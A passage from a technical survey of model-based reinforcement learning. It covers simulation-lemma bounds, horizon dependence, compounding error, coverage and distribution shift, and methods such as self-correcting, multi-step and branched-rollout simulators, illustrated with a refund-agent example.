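Some authors call the simulation lemma linear in the horizon and others call the same bound quadratic, depending on whether they count the horizon factor inside V_max, the largest possible value. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, writes the bound as V_max/(1−γ) times the average L1 error along the policy's real path, and calls it linear because he counts only the explicit 1/(1−γ). With rewards of up to 1 per step, V_max is itself 1/(1−γ), so substituting it gives a factor of 1/(1−γ)².

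*Ask to Learn* (2026) uses the quadratic form. Its penalty for a flawed simulator includes the term H(H+1)η, where η measures the flaw. The factor H(H+1) comes from adding up the number of steps remaining at each step. For H = 50, the term equals 2,550η.

The standard bounds for the refund task show the difference, again with ε_P = 0.01.

| Rewards in a 50-step task | Highest return | Standard bound on the error | Share of the highest return |
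|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 at every step | 50 | H(H−1)ε_P/2 = 12.25 | 24.5% |
| Up to 1, at the end only | 1 | Hε_P = 0.5 | 50% |

The bound in the top row is quadratic in the horizon when measured in points, and the bound in the bottom row is linear. Both are linear when measured as a share of the highest return. The share is usually better for comparing tasks of different lengths, because an error of 10 points is 20% of the highest return in a 50-point task but only 2% in a 500-point one.

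The choice of convention also affects comparisons between methods. Jiang calls linear growth "the best one can hope for" from algorithms that learn from single transitions. He adds that popular model-free methods, which learn a policy or its values from experience without a simulator, often have a quadratic dependence on the horizon when they search for a good policy. The simulation lemma's bound is also quadratic when V_max is written out, so a reader who compared the two in that form would wrongly conclude that both approaches are equally sensitive to the horizon.

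### Planning with a shorter horizon

A designer usually can't change the horizon over which real-world rewards count, but can train the policy with a shorter one. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) show why this may produce a better policy even when computing time isn't a constraint.

They assume that the rewards are known and non-negative and that the simulator's transition probabilities come from counting n sampled outcomes of every action in every state. The planner finds the simulator's best policy for a discount factor γ, which may be smaller than the task's own factor, γ_task. The policy then runs in the real environment, where γ_task applies. With rewards of at most 1, the policy loss is, with probability at least 1−δ, no more than

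[1/(1−γ_task) − 1/(1−γ)] + 2/(1−γ)² · √( ln(2·S·A·N_γ/δ) / (2n) ).

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions. N_γ is the number of policies that are optimal for the known rewards at discount γ under at least one choice of transition probabilities.

The bracket, which is the difference between the two effective horizons, is the loss from ignoring distant rewards. The square-root term is the loss from the simulator's sampling errors, and it rises steeply with γ. Lowering γ increases the first loss and reduces the second, so the best γ is often an intermediate value. More data reduces the sampling errors, which makes a longer horizon worthwhile.

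N_γ connects this result to overfitting, the tendency of a flexible learner to fit noise in its data. At γ = 0, only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward can be optimal, assuming no ties. As γ rises, the set of candidates can only gain policies, and in almost every task it eventually includes nearly all of them. A long horizon thus gives the planner more policies to choose from, including some that look good only because of sampling errors.

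Jiang and colleagues drew 1,000 random tasks with 10 states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. They fitted simulators to between 5 and 50 short runs of random actions. On average, the best discount factor for planning was below 0.65 at every data size, and it rose with the amount of data. They also used cross-validation to choose the discount factor, planning policies from one part of the data and testing them on the rest. This worked nearly as well as using the best fixed discount factor at each data size.

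The bound is too loose to use for choosing γ. With 10 states, two actions, 10,000 samples of each action in each state and 95% confidence, the bound covering all 1,024 policies is about 520 at γ = 0.99, although the maximum return is only 100. The best choice of γ, near 0.9, lowers the bound only to 95. The bracketed term alone is about 90 at that γ, because it covers the case where all the valuable rewards lie beyond the shorter horizon.

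How much return an agent loses by planning over a short horizon depends on the task. If an agent can take 1 point now or wait 30 steps for 5 points, the delayed reward is worth 3.7 at γ = 0.99 but only 0.2 at γ = 0.9, so an agent planning with the lower γ wrongly takes the 1 point. If no immediate reward competes with the delayed one, the lower γ may do no harm. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari look for properties of the rewards and transitions that limit this loss when the simulator is accurate.

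The square-root term covers errors that come from a limited number of independent samples, so it does not apply to the errors of a language model or a physics engine. The rest of the argument still works if that term is replaced with twice the tight bound, evaluated at the planning discount. With ε_P = 0.01 and γ_task = 0.99, planning at γ = 0.975 lowers the upper bound on policy loss from 99.5 to 82.4, and 60 of the 82.4 comes from ignoring distant rewards. Developers can also shorten the simulated runs while keeping the task's discount factor.

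### Bounds without the horizon

Some theorems about learned simulators contain no horizon at all. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds*, prove one for a learner that has K recorded runs of the real environment and a finite list of M candidate models. Their learner keeps every model that explains the records nearly as well as the best-fitting one. It then picks the policy whose lowest value across those models is highest. With probability at least 1−δ, its real value falls short of that of any chosen comparison policy by at most a constant times

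√(C · Var · ln(M/δ)/K) + C · ln(M/δ)/K.

Var is the variance of the comparison policy's return across runs, and C measures how poorly the records cover the states and actions that this policy visits. The number of steps H does not appear in the bound.

Part of the improvement comes from using the variance of values where the usual proof uses their range. A wrong next-state distribution changes the expected value very little if the likely next states all have similar values. The variances of the individual steps add up to the variance of the whole return. If the total return lies between 0 and 1, that sum is at most 1/4 for a run of any length.

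The rest comes from the data. K runs of H steps contain K × H transitions, all from the same transition function, so longer runs provide more evidence about it. The squared error per step then shrinks roughly as 1/(KH), and over the H steps of a new run it adds up to about 1/K. This is consistent with Lobel and Parr, whose bound holds ε_P fixed as the task gets longer. A designer can use a horizon-free theorem to decide how many real runs to collect, but not to judge how far to trust an existing simulator, because one with a transition error of 0.01 still becomes less reliable over longer tasks.

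If the real environment and the comparison policy are both deterministic, Var is zero and the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/K instead of 1/√K. Halving it then takes twice as many runs rather than four times as many.

The theorem of Wang and colleagues applies only if the total reward of a run is at most 1, though it may all arrive in a single step. The rewards must also be known, and the transition probabilities must be the same at every step. Finally, the list of candidates must contain the real environment exactly, a condition no designer can expect a language model to meet.

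Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, do not need the list of models because they consider only tasks with a finite number of states S and actions A. Their agent learns during K runs in the real environment, and its regret is the total return it loses over those runs compared with the best policy. They show that the regret is at most √(SAK) + S⁸A³, apart from constants and logarithms of quantities other than H. They keep the assumptions of known rewards, fixed transition probabilities and a total reward of at most 1. They note that a dependence on √H is generally unavoidable if the transitions may change from step to step.

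Removing the last dependence on the horizon makes another term in the bound much larger. With 10 states and two actions, that term, S⁸A³, is 800 million. Since a run can lose at most 1 point, the bound is uninformative until the agent has completed roughly that many runs. An earlier bound that Zhou and colleagues list for comparison keeps a factor of log H, but its corresponding term is only S²A log H, which is below 3,000 even for a task of a million steps.

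The refund agent's transcripts almost never repeat, so longer claims provide more evidence about the same transitions only if the model generalizes from one transcript to another.

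## Compounding error when predictions are fed back

A simulated run starts from a real state, but at each later step the simulator's input is its own previous output, including any errors. The resulting growth in prediction error is called compounding error.

How fast the error grows depends on how we measure it. Total variation never exceeds 1, but the distance between the predicted and real states has no fixed limit. In a system that amplifies small differences, this distance can grow exponentially until the states are as far apart as the system allows.

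### How distances grow

Suppose a robot whose movements involve no randomness carries out the same fixed list of actions in the simulator and in reality. From any state, the simulator predicts the next state to within a distance ε, which is a length, such as a millimetre, and not a probability. Suppose also that one simulator step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most L, called the simulator's Lipschitz constant. L is below 1 for a system that settles down and above 1 for a pole balanced on its end, where a small tilt soon becomes a large one.

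Let d_n be the distance between the simulated and real states after n steps. To bound it, consider what the simulator would have predicted from the real state of the previous step. That prediction lies within ε of the real next state. It also lies within L·d_{n−1} of the simulated next state, because the simulator produced both from inputs that were d_{n−1} apart. Therefore

d_n ≤ L·d_{n−1} + ε.

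Both runs start in the same state, so d_0 = 0. Applying the inequality H times gives

d_H ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1).

At L = 1, the sum is simply Hε.

| Stretch per step, L | Error after 50 steps | If ε is 1 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 10ε | 1 cm |
| 1 | 50ε | 5 cm |
| 1.1 | about 1,164ε | 1.16 m |

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved the formula for random transitions too. They measure error with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance between simulated and real outcomes over all ways of pairing them. They also show that the formula can hold with equality. If the real system multiplies its state by L at each step, and the simulator does the same and then adds ε, the error after H steps is exactly ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1).

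The benefit of a more accurate simulator depends on L. At L = 1, halving ε doubles the number of steps before the accumulated error reaches a given size. At L = 1.1, an error of 1 mm per step grows to a metre in 49 steps, and halving the per-step error to 0.5 mm only delays this to step 56.

In the theorem of Asadi and colleagues, L is the smaller of the simulator's Lipschitz constant and the real environment's. A designer can make L as small as desired by making the simulator's neural network smoother, but this raises ε. For example, if the real system doubles the distance between two states and the simulator leaves it unchanged, the simulator must be wrong about at least one of them by at least half their original distance. Asadi and colleagues saw this trade-off in two standard control tasks, Cart Pole and Pendulum. They trained simulators with different limits on the size of the network's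 weights, trained a policy in each and tested it on the actual task. The best policies came from simulators with an intermediate limit.

### From distance to return

An error in the predicted state affects the return only if the reward differs between the predicted and real states. Asadi and colleagues assume the reward changes by at most L_r per unit of distance between states. If the reward function is exact and γL is below 1, the evaluation error is at most γL_rε/((1−γ)(1−γL)).

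*On Training in Imagination* extends this result to learned rewards and to policies that react to the state. Such a policy adds a second source of growth, because once the two states differ, its actions differ too. For a deterministic policy and deterministic dynamics, the bound is

|V^π − V̂^π| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γL_r(1+L_π)ε / ((1−γ)(1 − γL_f(1+L_π))).

L_π limits how much the action changes per unit change in the state, and L_f limits how much the next state changes per unit of combined change in state and action. If the state changes by d, the action changes by at most L_πd, so the next state changes by at most L_f(1+L_π)d. The factor L_f(1+L_π) therefore replaces L, and the bound requires γL_f(1+L_π) < 1.

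At γ = 0.99, this is the growth limit of about 1% per step mentioned earlier. The bound becomes very large well before the product reaches its limit.

| L_f(1+L_π) at γ = 0.99 | Multiplier of L_r(1+L_π)ε |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 908 |
| 1 | 9,900 |
| 1.01 | 990,000 |
| 1.0101… or more | no bound |

Many well-behaved systems fail this condition. Suppose a robot hand moves by exactly the amount of the action, s′ = s + a, and the policy corrects half of any displacement at each step, a = −0.5s. Together they halve every displacement, so errors die out quickly. But L_f is 1 and L_π is 0.5, so the product is 1.5 and the bound does not apply. The product accounts for the size of the policy's reaction but not for its direction, which is opposite to the displacement. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a bound of the same form, but with a single constant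 for the policy and simulator together, which would be 0.5 for the robot hand.

A policy that switches abruptly between actions, as the refund agent does when it chooses which button to press, has no finite L_π.

*On Training in Imagination* does not cover the case where the condition fails. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the evaluation error is still bounded, because the real and simulated rewards at any step differ by at most 1. Suppose L = 1.1 for the policy and dynamics together, the reward depends only on the state and changes by at most 1 per metre, and γ = 0.99. With ε = 1 mm, capping the reward difference at 1 for each step gives an error bound of about 68, out of a maximum return of 100. With ε a thousand times smaller, the bound is still about 33.

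The bound in *On Training in Imagination* is usually far too pessimistic. In tests on 525 artificial configurations with known constants, it always held, but the median ratio of the bound to the actual error was about 65. In the least favourable configurations, however, the actual error was more than 99% of the bound, so a designer can't safely estimate the error by dividing the bound by 65.

The same paper uses the bound to split a data budget between recorded transitions and reward labels, assuming that each error falls as a power of the number of samples. The more the policy and dynamics amplify displacements, the larger the share that should go to transitions. Because the formula relies on worst-case constants, it can overstate that share.

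### Squared error and total variation

Learned simulators have a bad reputation for compounding error, even though their dependence on the horizon is favourable in theory. Jiang argues that this is because developers usually train them to reduce a different one-step error from the one in the lemma.

In the theory, the simulator outputs probabilities, and maximum likelihood training makes the recorded next states as likely as possible. Given enough data and a family of models that contains the real environment, this produces a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions. Total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so it is also small.

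Many simulators output a single predicted state and are trained to minimize its squared distance from the recorded state. A small squared error does not guarantee a small total variation distance, which is 1 even when a robot hand's predicted position is off by one millimetre.

Squared error is also a problem when outcomes are random, because the prediction that minimizes it is the average of the possible outcomes, which may never happen. Asadi and colleagues tested a model that predicts this average, using a grid world with two ghosts that move at random. The ghosts' average movement is zero, so in the model they stood still, and planning with it failed.

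The refund simulator is closer to the theory, because language models output probabilities and usually learn by maximum likelihood. But the inequality above guarantees the transition error of 1 in 3,960 from the earlier example only if the model is extremely accurate, with a KL divergence below about 0.00000013 for a whole screen.

Squared error is a reasonable target if similar states have similar values. If the dynamics are deterministic, the rewards are exact, and the simulated value changes by at most L_V per unit of distance, then the identity behind the lemma bounds the evaluation error by γL_V/(1−γ) times the average one-step distance along the policy's real path. Jiang gives linear control with quadratic costs as an example where this works in theory and in practice. There the values are smooth, and minimizing squared error is the same as maximum likelihood if the noise is Gaussian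 with known variance.

This bound contains no L^H, but it still accounts for the exponential growth above through L_V. Asadi and colleagues show that L_V is at most L_r/(1−γL) when γL is below 1, and substituting this gives back their bound on the evaluation error. When γL exceeds 1, two nearly identical states can have very different values, such as a cup just on the edge of a table and one just over it, so a small squared error guarantees little.

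### Impossible states

*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) shows how a seemingly harmless flaw can ruin a simulator. Its example is a video game called Shooter, in which a spaceship fires at three targets. Each shot loses 1 point. Hitting a target earns 10 points, or 20 if the bullet hits the column containing a small bullseye, which moves back and forth across the target. The simulator predicts each pixel of the next image from the current image alone. It can perfectly predict everything except where a bullseye will move from the centre, because a single image doesn't show which way the bullseye is moving.

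An agent could play well without ever hitting a bullseye on purpose. But when the simulator mispredicts a bullseye, it produces an image that the game would never show. It was not trained on such images, so its next prediction contains more errors. Within a few steps the targets tend to disappear, and planning with the simulator becomes useless. This happens even though Talvitie's simulator has the lowest one-step error possible for a model of its type.

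Other models of the same type make the same errors on real images but give sensible predictions when the input is slightly wrong. The targets then remain in the predicted images, and the simulator is useful for planning. Both kinds of model score the same when tested on recorded transitions, because every input in the records is real.

Jiang cites Talvitie's work as evidence for his explanation. A simulator with a small total variation error would produce real images most of the time.

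### Training on the simulator's own outputs

Talvitie's remedy is to include the simulator's own mistakes in its training data. The developer runs the same actions in the real environment and in the simulator, and trains the simulator to predict the next real state from its own current state, which may be wrong. The simulator learns to return to the real path after an error.

The usual bound counts a wrong prediction again at every remaining step. Talvitie proves a bound that counts each error once, but measures the errors on states the simulator generates. He shows that this bound is never larger than the usual one if the real environment is deterministic and the policy chooses actions without looking at the state. His planner uses one such policy, choosing actions at random, for its simulated runs.

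In Shooter with moving bullseyes, this training produced a good policy, while the same planner failed with a simulator trained only on real inputs. When Talvitie fixed the bullseyes in place, so that the simulator could be perfect, training on real inputs worked better.

The method can also make a simulator worse. Talvitie's theory uses a separate model for each step of the run. When he used one model for all steps, performance fell as the training runs grew longer, even with fixed bullseyes. If the targets have vanished from the simulated image but remain in the real one, the simulator learns that targets can appear out of nowhere, which causes new errors in the next round of training. Shorter training runs reduced the problem, but Talvitie had no principled way to choose their length.

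Randomness is a more basic obstacle. Suppose a coin lands heads in the real environment and tails in the simulator, and is not flipped again. The training example then has tails as its input and heads as its target, so even a perfect simulator counts as wrong. Similarly, if the live refund system timed out while the simulator generated a confirmation page, the training example would pair the confirmation page with whatever followed the time-out.

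### Predicting several steps at once

*Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulator that does not take its own predictions as input. It consists of H separate functions, where the h-th takes the real starting state and a list of h actions and directly predicts the state h steps later. The policy still chooses each action from the latest predicted state, but that action is then added to the list, and the next prediction starts again from the real starting state.

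For an undiscounted task, their bound for an ordinary one-step simulator weights the error at step h by the H − h steps that remain. With H = 50 and an average error of ε at each step, the weighted errors total 1,225ε. Their bound for the multi-step model adds up the errors of the 49 predictions without weighting them, so if each is also ε, the total is 49ε. Each bound is its total multiplied by the reward's Lipschitz constant.

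The comparison depends on how hard it is to predict many steps ahead. Asadi and colleagues argue that the error of the h-step function grows slowly with h, but they assume its error on the training data is the same for every h. That assumption is doubtful for a system that amplifies differences between states. At L = 1.1, a displacement in the starting state can grow 117-fold over 50 steps, and the 50-step function has to reproduce that sensitivity. One-step simulators also do much worse at this value of L than the factor of 1,225 suggests. In the linear example that attains the growth formula, their errors over the 50 steps add up to more than 11,000ε.

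Asadi and colleagues used simulated runs of up to 8 steps to estimate values while training a policy on Cart Pole, Acrobot and Lunar Lander. The multi-step model matched or beat the one-step model in all three tasks and predicted distant states more accurately. Learning the simulator takes H times as much computation because it requires training H functions, although the total running time in these experiments less than doubled. The main theorems assume deterministic transitions, but the paper also extends them to random ones.

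### Choosing how far to simulate

A designer can also limit compounding error by ending simulated runs early. The usual method adds the rewards from h simulated steps to γ^h times a learned estimate of the last state's value. A small h gives the simulator's errors fewer steps to grow, but makes the result depend more on the value estimate, which has errors of its own.

The best rollout length h may differ from state to state. A robot's simulator may be accurate in open space, for example, but not near walls. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) therefore learn to predict how much error will accumulate from each state. They treat the simulator's one-step error on each recorded transition as a reward, so that a standard reinforcement learning method can estimate the total error over the next h steps. The error in the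 simulated value is at most a constant times this total, but the constant is unknown, so the bound can't give a precise cut-off for h. Instead, they average the results for all h up to a maximum and give less weight to those with larger predicted errors.

They tested this in a maze of four rooms, with a simulator that was perfect in three rooms and moved the agent to a random position in the fourth. Their method learned to simulate zero steps in the fourth room, and it found a good policy faster than a model-free method. Simulating a fixed five steps everywhere made learning diverge.

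The results were weaker when the simulator was still learning. In four continuous control tasks, the method did no better than the baselines, probably because the error estimates lagged behind the changing simulator. The method beat the baselines once Xiao and colleagues trained the simulator only on the half of each batch with the smallest predicted errors. The simulator then learned the easy parts of the task, and the error estimates limited its use elsewhere.

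### Simulated runs of hundreds of steps

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed set of records, without further access to the real environment. Most methods guard against simulator errors with short simulated runs and penalties for uncertainty. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) drops the penalties and lets the runs continue for hundreds of steps.

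Their reason is that longer runs give less weight to the learned value estimate at the end of each run. With no penalty for unfamiliar actions, this estimate tends to be far too high, and training favours the actions it overrates. At γ = 0.99, the estimate's weight is 0.95 after 5 steps but only 0.13 after 200. The simulated rewards make up the rest of the total, so long runs help only if those rewards remain accurate.

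To keep simulated runs accurate, Ni and colleagues train 100 neural networks on the records and use one for each run. They end the run when the networks' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the records. They also apply layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network to a fixed overall size. This limits how far the predicted state can move in one step, so its distance from the starting state grows at most linearly with the number of steps.

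The limit restricts only movement, so a prediction can stay within it and still be wrong. But it prevents the runaway growth in which one absurd prediction leads to an even more absurd one.

Ni and colleagues measured the effect with 200 simulated runs of HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot. They continued the runs past the usual cut-off and computed the root-mean-square difference between predicted and real states at each step. Without layer normalization, the predicted states diverged at around 10 steps and the error grew sharply. With it, the predicted states stayed bounded, the state error grew far less and the reward predictions were more stable. Disagreement between the networks' predictions also correlated strongly with the error, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

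In 21 of the 23 tasks with a 1,000-step limit, a quarter of the simulated runs lasted at least a certain number of steps, which ranged from 64 to 512 depending on the task. The table compares the real returns of the resulting policies with those of the best competing method that also learns a simulator. A score of 0 is roughly the return of a random policy, and 100 is that of an expert.

| Benchmark | Datasets | Ni and colleagues | Best competing method |
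|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit (robotic hand) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

The method had the best average score so far on 7 of the 33 datasets, though only 3 of these gains were statistically significant. It trailed in all four overall averages, and by a wide margin in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze. Ni and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of the data, rewards that are scarce, and contact with the ground and walls that is hard to model.

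The clearest evidence for long runs comes from an experiment in which Ni and colleagues shortened them. When they ended runs once disagreement reached its 90th percentile on the recorded data, the average score on D4RL locomotion fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the value estimates rose far above the returns the policies earned. This doesn't show that long runs are always better, since methods with penalties do well with short ones.

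Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment, as is common in this field. A designer who can't run such tests would have to choose the settings another way and might get lower returns.

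## Where the error is measured: coverage and distribution shift

The simulation lemma requires a limit on ε_P, the simulator's largest transition error over all states and actions. No finite set of records can establish this limit without further assumptions, because the simulator may be completely wrong about a screen that the records don't contain. Records can only be used to estimate the average error over the states they contain. A bound based on average error is therefore easier to use, but it depends on how closely the states the policy visits match the recorded ones.

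### The averaged lemma

Write ε_P(π) for the total variation distance between the simulated and real next states, averaged over the states and actions that policy π visits in the real environment, with later visits discounted. Write ε_R(π) for the average reward error over the same visits. The averaged simulation lemma is

|V^π(s₀) − V̂^π(s₀)| ≤ ε_R(π)/(1−γ) + γε_P(π)/(1−γ)².

The proof starts from the real-occupancy form of the exact identity behind the lemma and bounds the error at each state by that state's own transition error instead of the largest one. The centring step makes the transition part about half the size of Jiang's bound, given earlier.

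When the error is averaged over the steps the policy takes, one rarely visited bad screen no longer makes the bound large. At γ = 0.99, a screen that the simulator always gets wrong raised the original bound to 9,900. If the policy spends one step in 100,000 on that screen, the averaged bound is about 0.1.

The refund company can estimate the simulator's average error on the states its clerks visit by testing it on records kept out of training. But the agent it wants to deploy may visit quite different states, a mismatch known as distribution shift.

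### The coverage ratio

Let d^π(s, a) be the discounted share of its time that π spends taking action a in state s, and let ν(s, a) be the share of recorded steps with the same state and action. The coverage ratio, which Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use to compare the two, is

C(π) = the largest value of d^π(s, a)/ν(s, a) over all states and actions.

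Each state-action pair has at most C(π) times as much weight under the policy as in the records, so ε_P(π) ≤ C(π) · ε_P(ν), where ε_P(ν) is the average error on the records.

Suppose the refund system has an override screen that appears in 1 of every 1,000 recorded steps. If the simulator is completely wrong on that screen and exact everywhere else, its average error over the recorded steps is 0.001.

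| Policy's share of time on the override screen | Coverage ratio | Average error for the policy | Averaged bound at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000, like the clerks | 1 | 0.001 | 9.9 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.01 | 99 |
| 1 in 2 | 500 | 0.5 | 4,950 |

The same simulator is fairly reliable for the clerks' policy and useless for an agent that spends half its time on the override screen. Testing it on more of the clerks' records would not reveal the problem, because the average error would again be about 0.001. A test on 1,000 independent steps from those records would have a 37% chance of missing the override screen.

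Training can increase the ratio. Ross and Bagnell note that a simulator fitted to few examples of a region may make that region look better than it is, which encourages the policy to go there. If the policy reaches a state that is not in the records, the ratio is infinite.

The ratio is especially large when the state is a full transcript, as in the refund task. A transcript's probability is the product of the probabilities of the live system's responses and of the operator's choices. The response probabilities are the same for clerks and agent, so they cancel in the ratio. If the clerks choose evenly between two actions at each of 50 steps and the agent always takes the same one, the ratio is 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵. In a task where many histories lead back to the same state, it could be as low as 2. Here too, a useful guarantee has to assume that the simulator generalizes across transcripts.

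### From training loss to a guarantee

Training by maximum likelihood minimizes the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the simulator assigned to the next state that occurred. Even a perfect simulator has some log loss if the real environment is random. The excess over that minimum is, on average, the KL divergence between the real and simulated distributions. Pinsker's inequality, the earlier bound of √(KL/2) on total variation, also holds when total variation and KL are each replaced by their averages.

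Suppose the excess log loss on the records is 0.02 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and the agent's coverage ratio is 2.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Excess log loss on the records | 0.02 nats |
| Pinsker's inequality | total variation on the records at most √0.01 = 0.1 |
| Coverage ratio of 2 | total variation on the agent's states at most 0.2 |
| Averaged lemma at γ = 0.99, exact rewards | evaluation error at most 1,980 |

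The maximum return is 100, so a loss that looks small guarantees nothing about return. Pinsker's inequality is not the cause, because it can be nearly tight at this loss. A simulator that gives heads a probability of 0.6 when the coin is fair has an excess loss of 0.0204 nats and a total variation error of 0.1, almost the maximum the inequality allows. An excess loss of 0.02 nats per screen is already a demanding target for a language model, because the losses on all the screen's tokens add up. With 500 tokens per screen, the excess can average only 0.00004 nats per token.

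Multiplying the KL divergence by the ratio C(π) before taking the square root gives a tighter bound. The error on the agent's states is then at most √(C(π) · KL/2), which is 0.14 instead of 0.2 in this example. A ratio of 100 raises the bound tenfold instead of a hundredfold.

The excess loss is also hard to measure because a developer sees only the total log loss, which includes the unknown randomness of the real environment. Comparing two simulators on the same records is easy because that randomness cancels, but a single simulator's loss of 1.3 nats could come entirely from the randomness or partly from simulator error. Theoretical work usually avoids this problem by assuming that the family of models contains the real environment.

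Ross and Bagnell give a simpler measure for simulators that predict a single next state from a finite set. The total variation error of such a simulator is the fraction of its predictions that are wrong, which a developer can count.

Luo and colleagues present a version of the lemma that replaces the coverage ratio with the largest KL divergence, over all states, between the action probabilities of the new policy and those of the policy that produced the records. This version can be used without knowing which states the new policy will visit. But at γ = 0.99 and with rewards of at most 1, the policy term alone exceeds 100, the largest possible return, once that divergence passes 0.0000125. Changing the probabilities of two actions from 50% each to 50.25% and 49.75% produces a divergence that large.

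### Collecting data under the current policy

Ross and Bagnell study what happens when a developer fits a simulator to one batch of records and plans in it. In total variation distance, with known rewards, their bound on the policy loss is

ε_plan + (C(π̂) + C(π*)) · γε_P(ν)/(1−γ)².

Here π̂ is the policy the planner returns and π* is the best policy in the real environment, though any other policy can serve as the comparison. The term ε_plan is the planner's own shortfall, measured in the simulator. Ross and Bagnell construct cases in which the policy loss equals this bound.

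The ratio C(π*) is unavoidable, since no method can be expected to match a policy that mostly visits states and actions with hardly any records. C(π̂) is harder to deal with, because nobody knows π̂ when collecting the data. Spreading the data evenly over all states and actions protects against every π̂, but the ratio can then be as large as the number of state-action pairs. Collecting data this way also usually requires a system that the developer can set to any state, which isn't possible with a live refund system.

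Their remedy is to keep collecting data. In each round, the developer plans a policy in the current simulator and runs it in the real environment. Half of the new transitions come from these runs and half from a fixed exploration distribution, such as an expert's behaviour. The developer adds them to all earlier data, refits the simulator and plans again. If the first policy spends half its time on the override screen, about a quarter of the first round's data will show that screen, and the next simulator can learn it.

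After enough rounds, the bound on the policy loss becomes

ε_plan + 2C(π*) · γ(ε_model + ε_regret)/(1−γ)²,

where ε_plan is now an average over the rounds and C(π*) compares the best policy with the exploration distribution. The ratio C(π̂) has disappeared, because half of each round's data comes from the very policy that the simulator produced.

The guarantee has several requirements:

- The exploration distribution must cover a good policy, or C(π*) will be large.
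- The planner must find nearly the best policy in each simulator, at least on average over the rounds.
- Some simulator in the family must predict the combined data well. Its error is ε_model. The family need not contain the real environment, which is the main advance over earlier theory.
- The fitting method must have "no regret". Each simulator faces data from a policy planned in it, which it hasn't yet seen. Over many rounds, its average loss on such data must approach that of the best single simulator chosen in hindsight. The remaining gap is ε_regret.

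The guarantee applies to the best policy from all the rounds, or to one picked at random from all of them before each run. Finding the best policy requires testing on the real system. The final policy often does as well, but Ross and Bagnell can guarantee this only if the distribution of states that successive policies visit converges.

If the method fails despite a good planner and good exploration data, then no simulator in the family fits the combined data, and the developer needs a better family. By contrast, a simulator trained on a single batch of data can fit that data well and still produce a bad policy.

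Ross and Bagnell tested this on a helicopter simulator with 21 state variables and four controls, which served as the real environment. They used a learned linear model to make the helicopter hover in noise. They tried three exploration distributions: small random deviations from the desired flight path, an expert controller, and the same controller with added noise. Repeated data collection produced good hovering with all three, whereas a single batch did so with only one. The advantage persisted when they delayed the controls by one step, which the linear model could not represent exactly. An older method that used expert data only in the first round improved at first, then stalled because it lacked exploration data.

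The repeated tests are risky outside a laboratory because each round has an imperfect agent handle live claims, and the early agents are the most likely to do damage.

### Short runs from recorded states

Developers can also limit distribution shift by starting simulated runs from recorded states. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner et al., 2019) calls these branched rollouts. The simulator starts from a state that an earlier policy reached in the real environment, and the current policy acts in the simulator for k steps. The agent can therefore practise the late stages of a long task without a long simulated run.

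Their analysis compares the policy's real value with V_branch, the value of a run that follows the old policy in the real environment and then the new policy in the simulator for k steps. With rewards of at most 1, a little algebra turns their bound into

V^π ≥ V_branch − 2[ γ^k ε_π/(1−γ)² + 2ε_π/(1−γ) + k(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ) ].

The policy shift ε_π is the largest total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. The model error ε_m is the simulator's average transition error on states the old policy visits, at the time step where that average is largest. A longer rollout reduces the first term, because the old policy's behaviour matters less, but increases the last term, because the simulator's errors matter more.

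The bound is always tightest at k = 0, which means not using the simulator at all. Each extra step lowers the first term by at most ε_π/(1−γ) but raises the last by at least 2ε_π/(1−γ), even when the simulator is perfect on the recorded states. Janner and colleagues trace this to the expression ε_m + 2ε_π, which is based on the assumption that the simulator does not generalize beyond the old policy's states.

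They then measured how well simulators do generalize, by training one on a single policy's data and testing it on the policies that followed. The error rose as the policies moved away, but more slowly when the simulator had more training data. This led them to a second bound, which uses the simulator's error on the new policy's states, ε_m′:

V^π ≥ V_branch − 2[ γ^k ε_π/(1−γ)² + kε_m′/(1−γ) ].

Under the second bound, an extra step helps as long as γ^k ε_π is larger than ε_m′. With γ = 0.99, a policy shift of 0.1 and a model error of 0.05, the best length is 69 steps. At that length, the bound still allows a shortfall of about 1,690 on a scale of 100, compared with 2,000 at k = 0. It therefore gives a reason to use the simulator but no guarantee about the resulting policy.

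The practical algorithm, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), departs from the theory. The theory guarantees real improvement only if the simulated gain exceeds the bound, and its planner subtracts the bound as a penalty. MBPO has no such penalty. Janner and colleagues chose the rollout lengths by experiment, using one step in some tasks and a length that grew during training from 1 to 15 or 25 in others.

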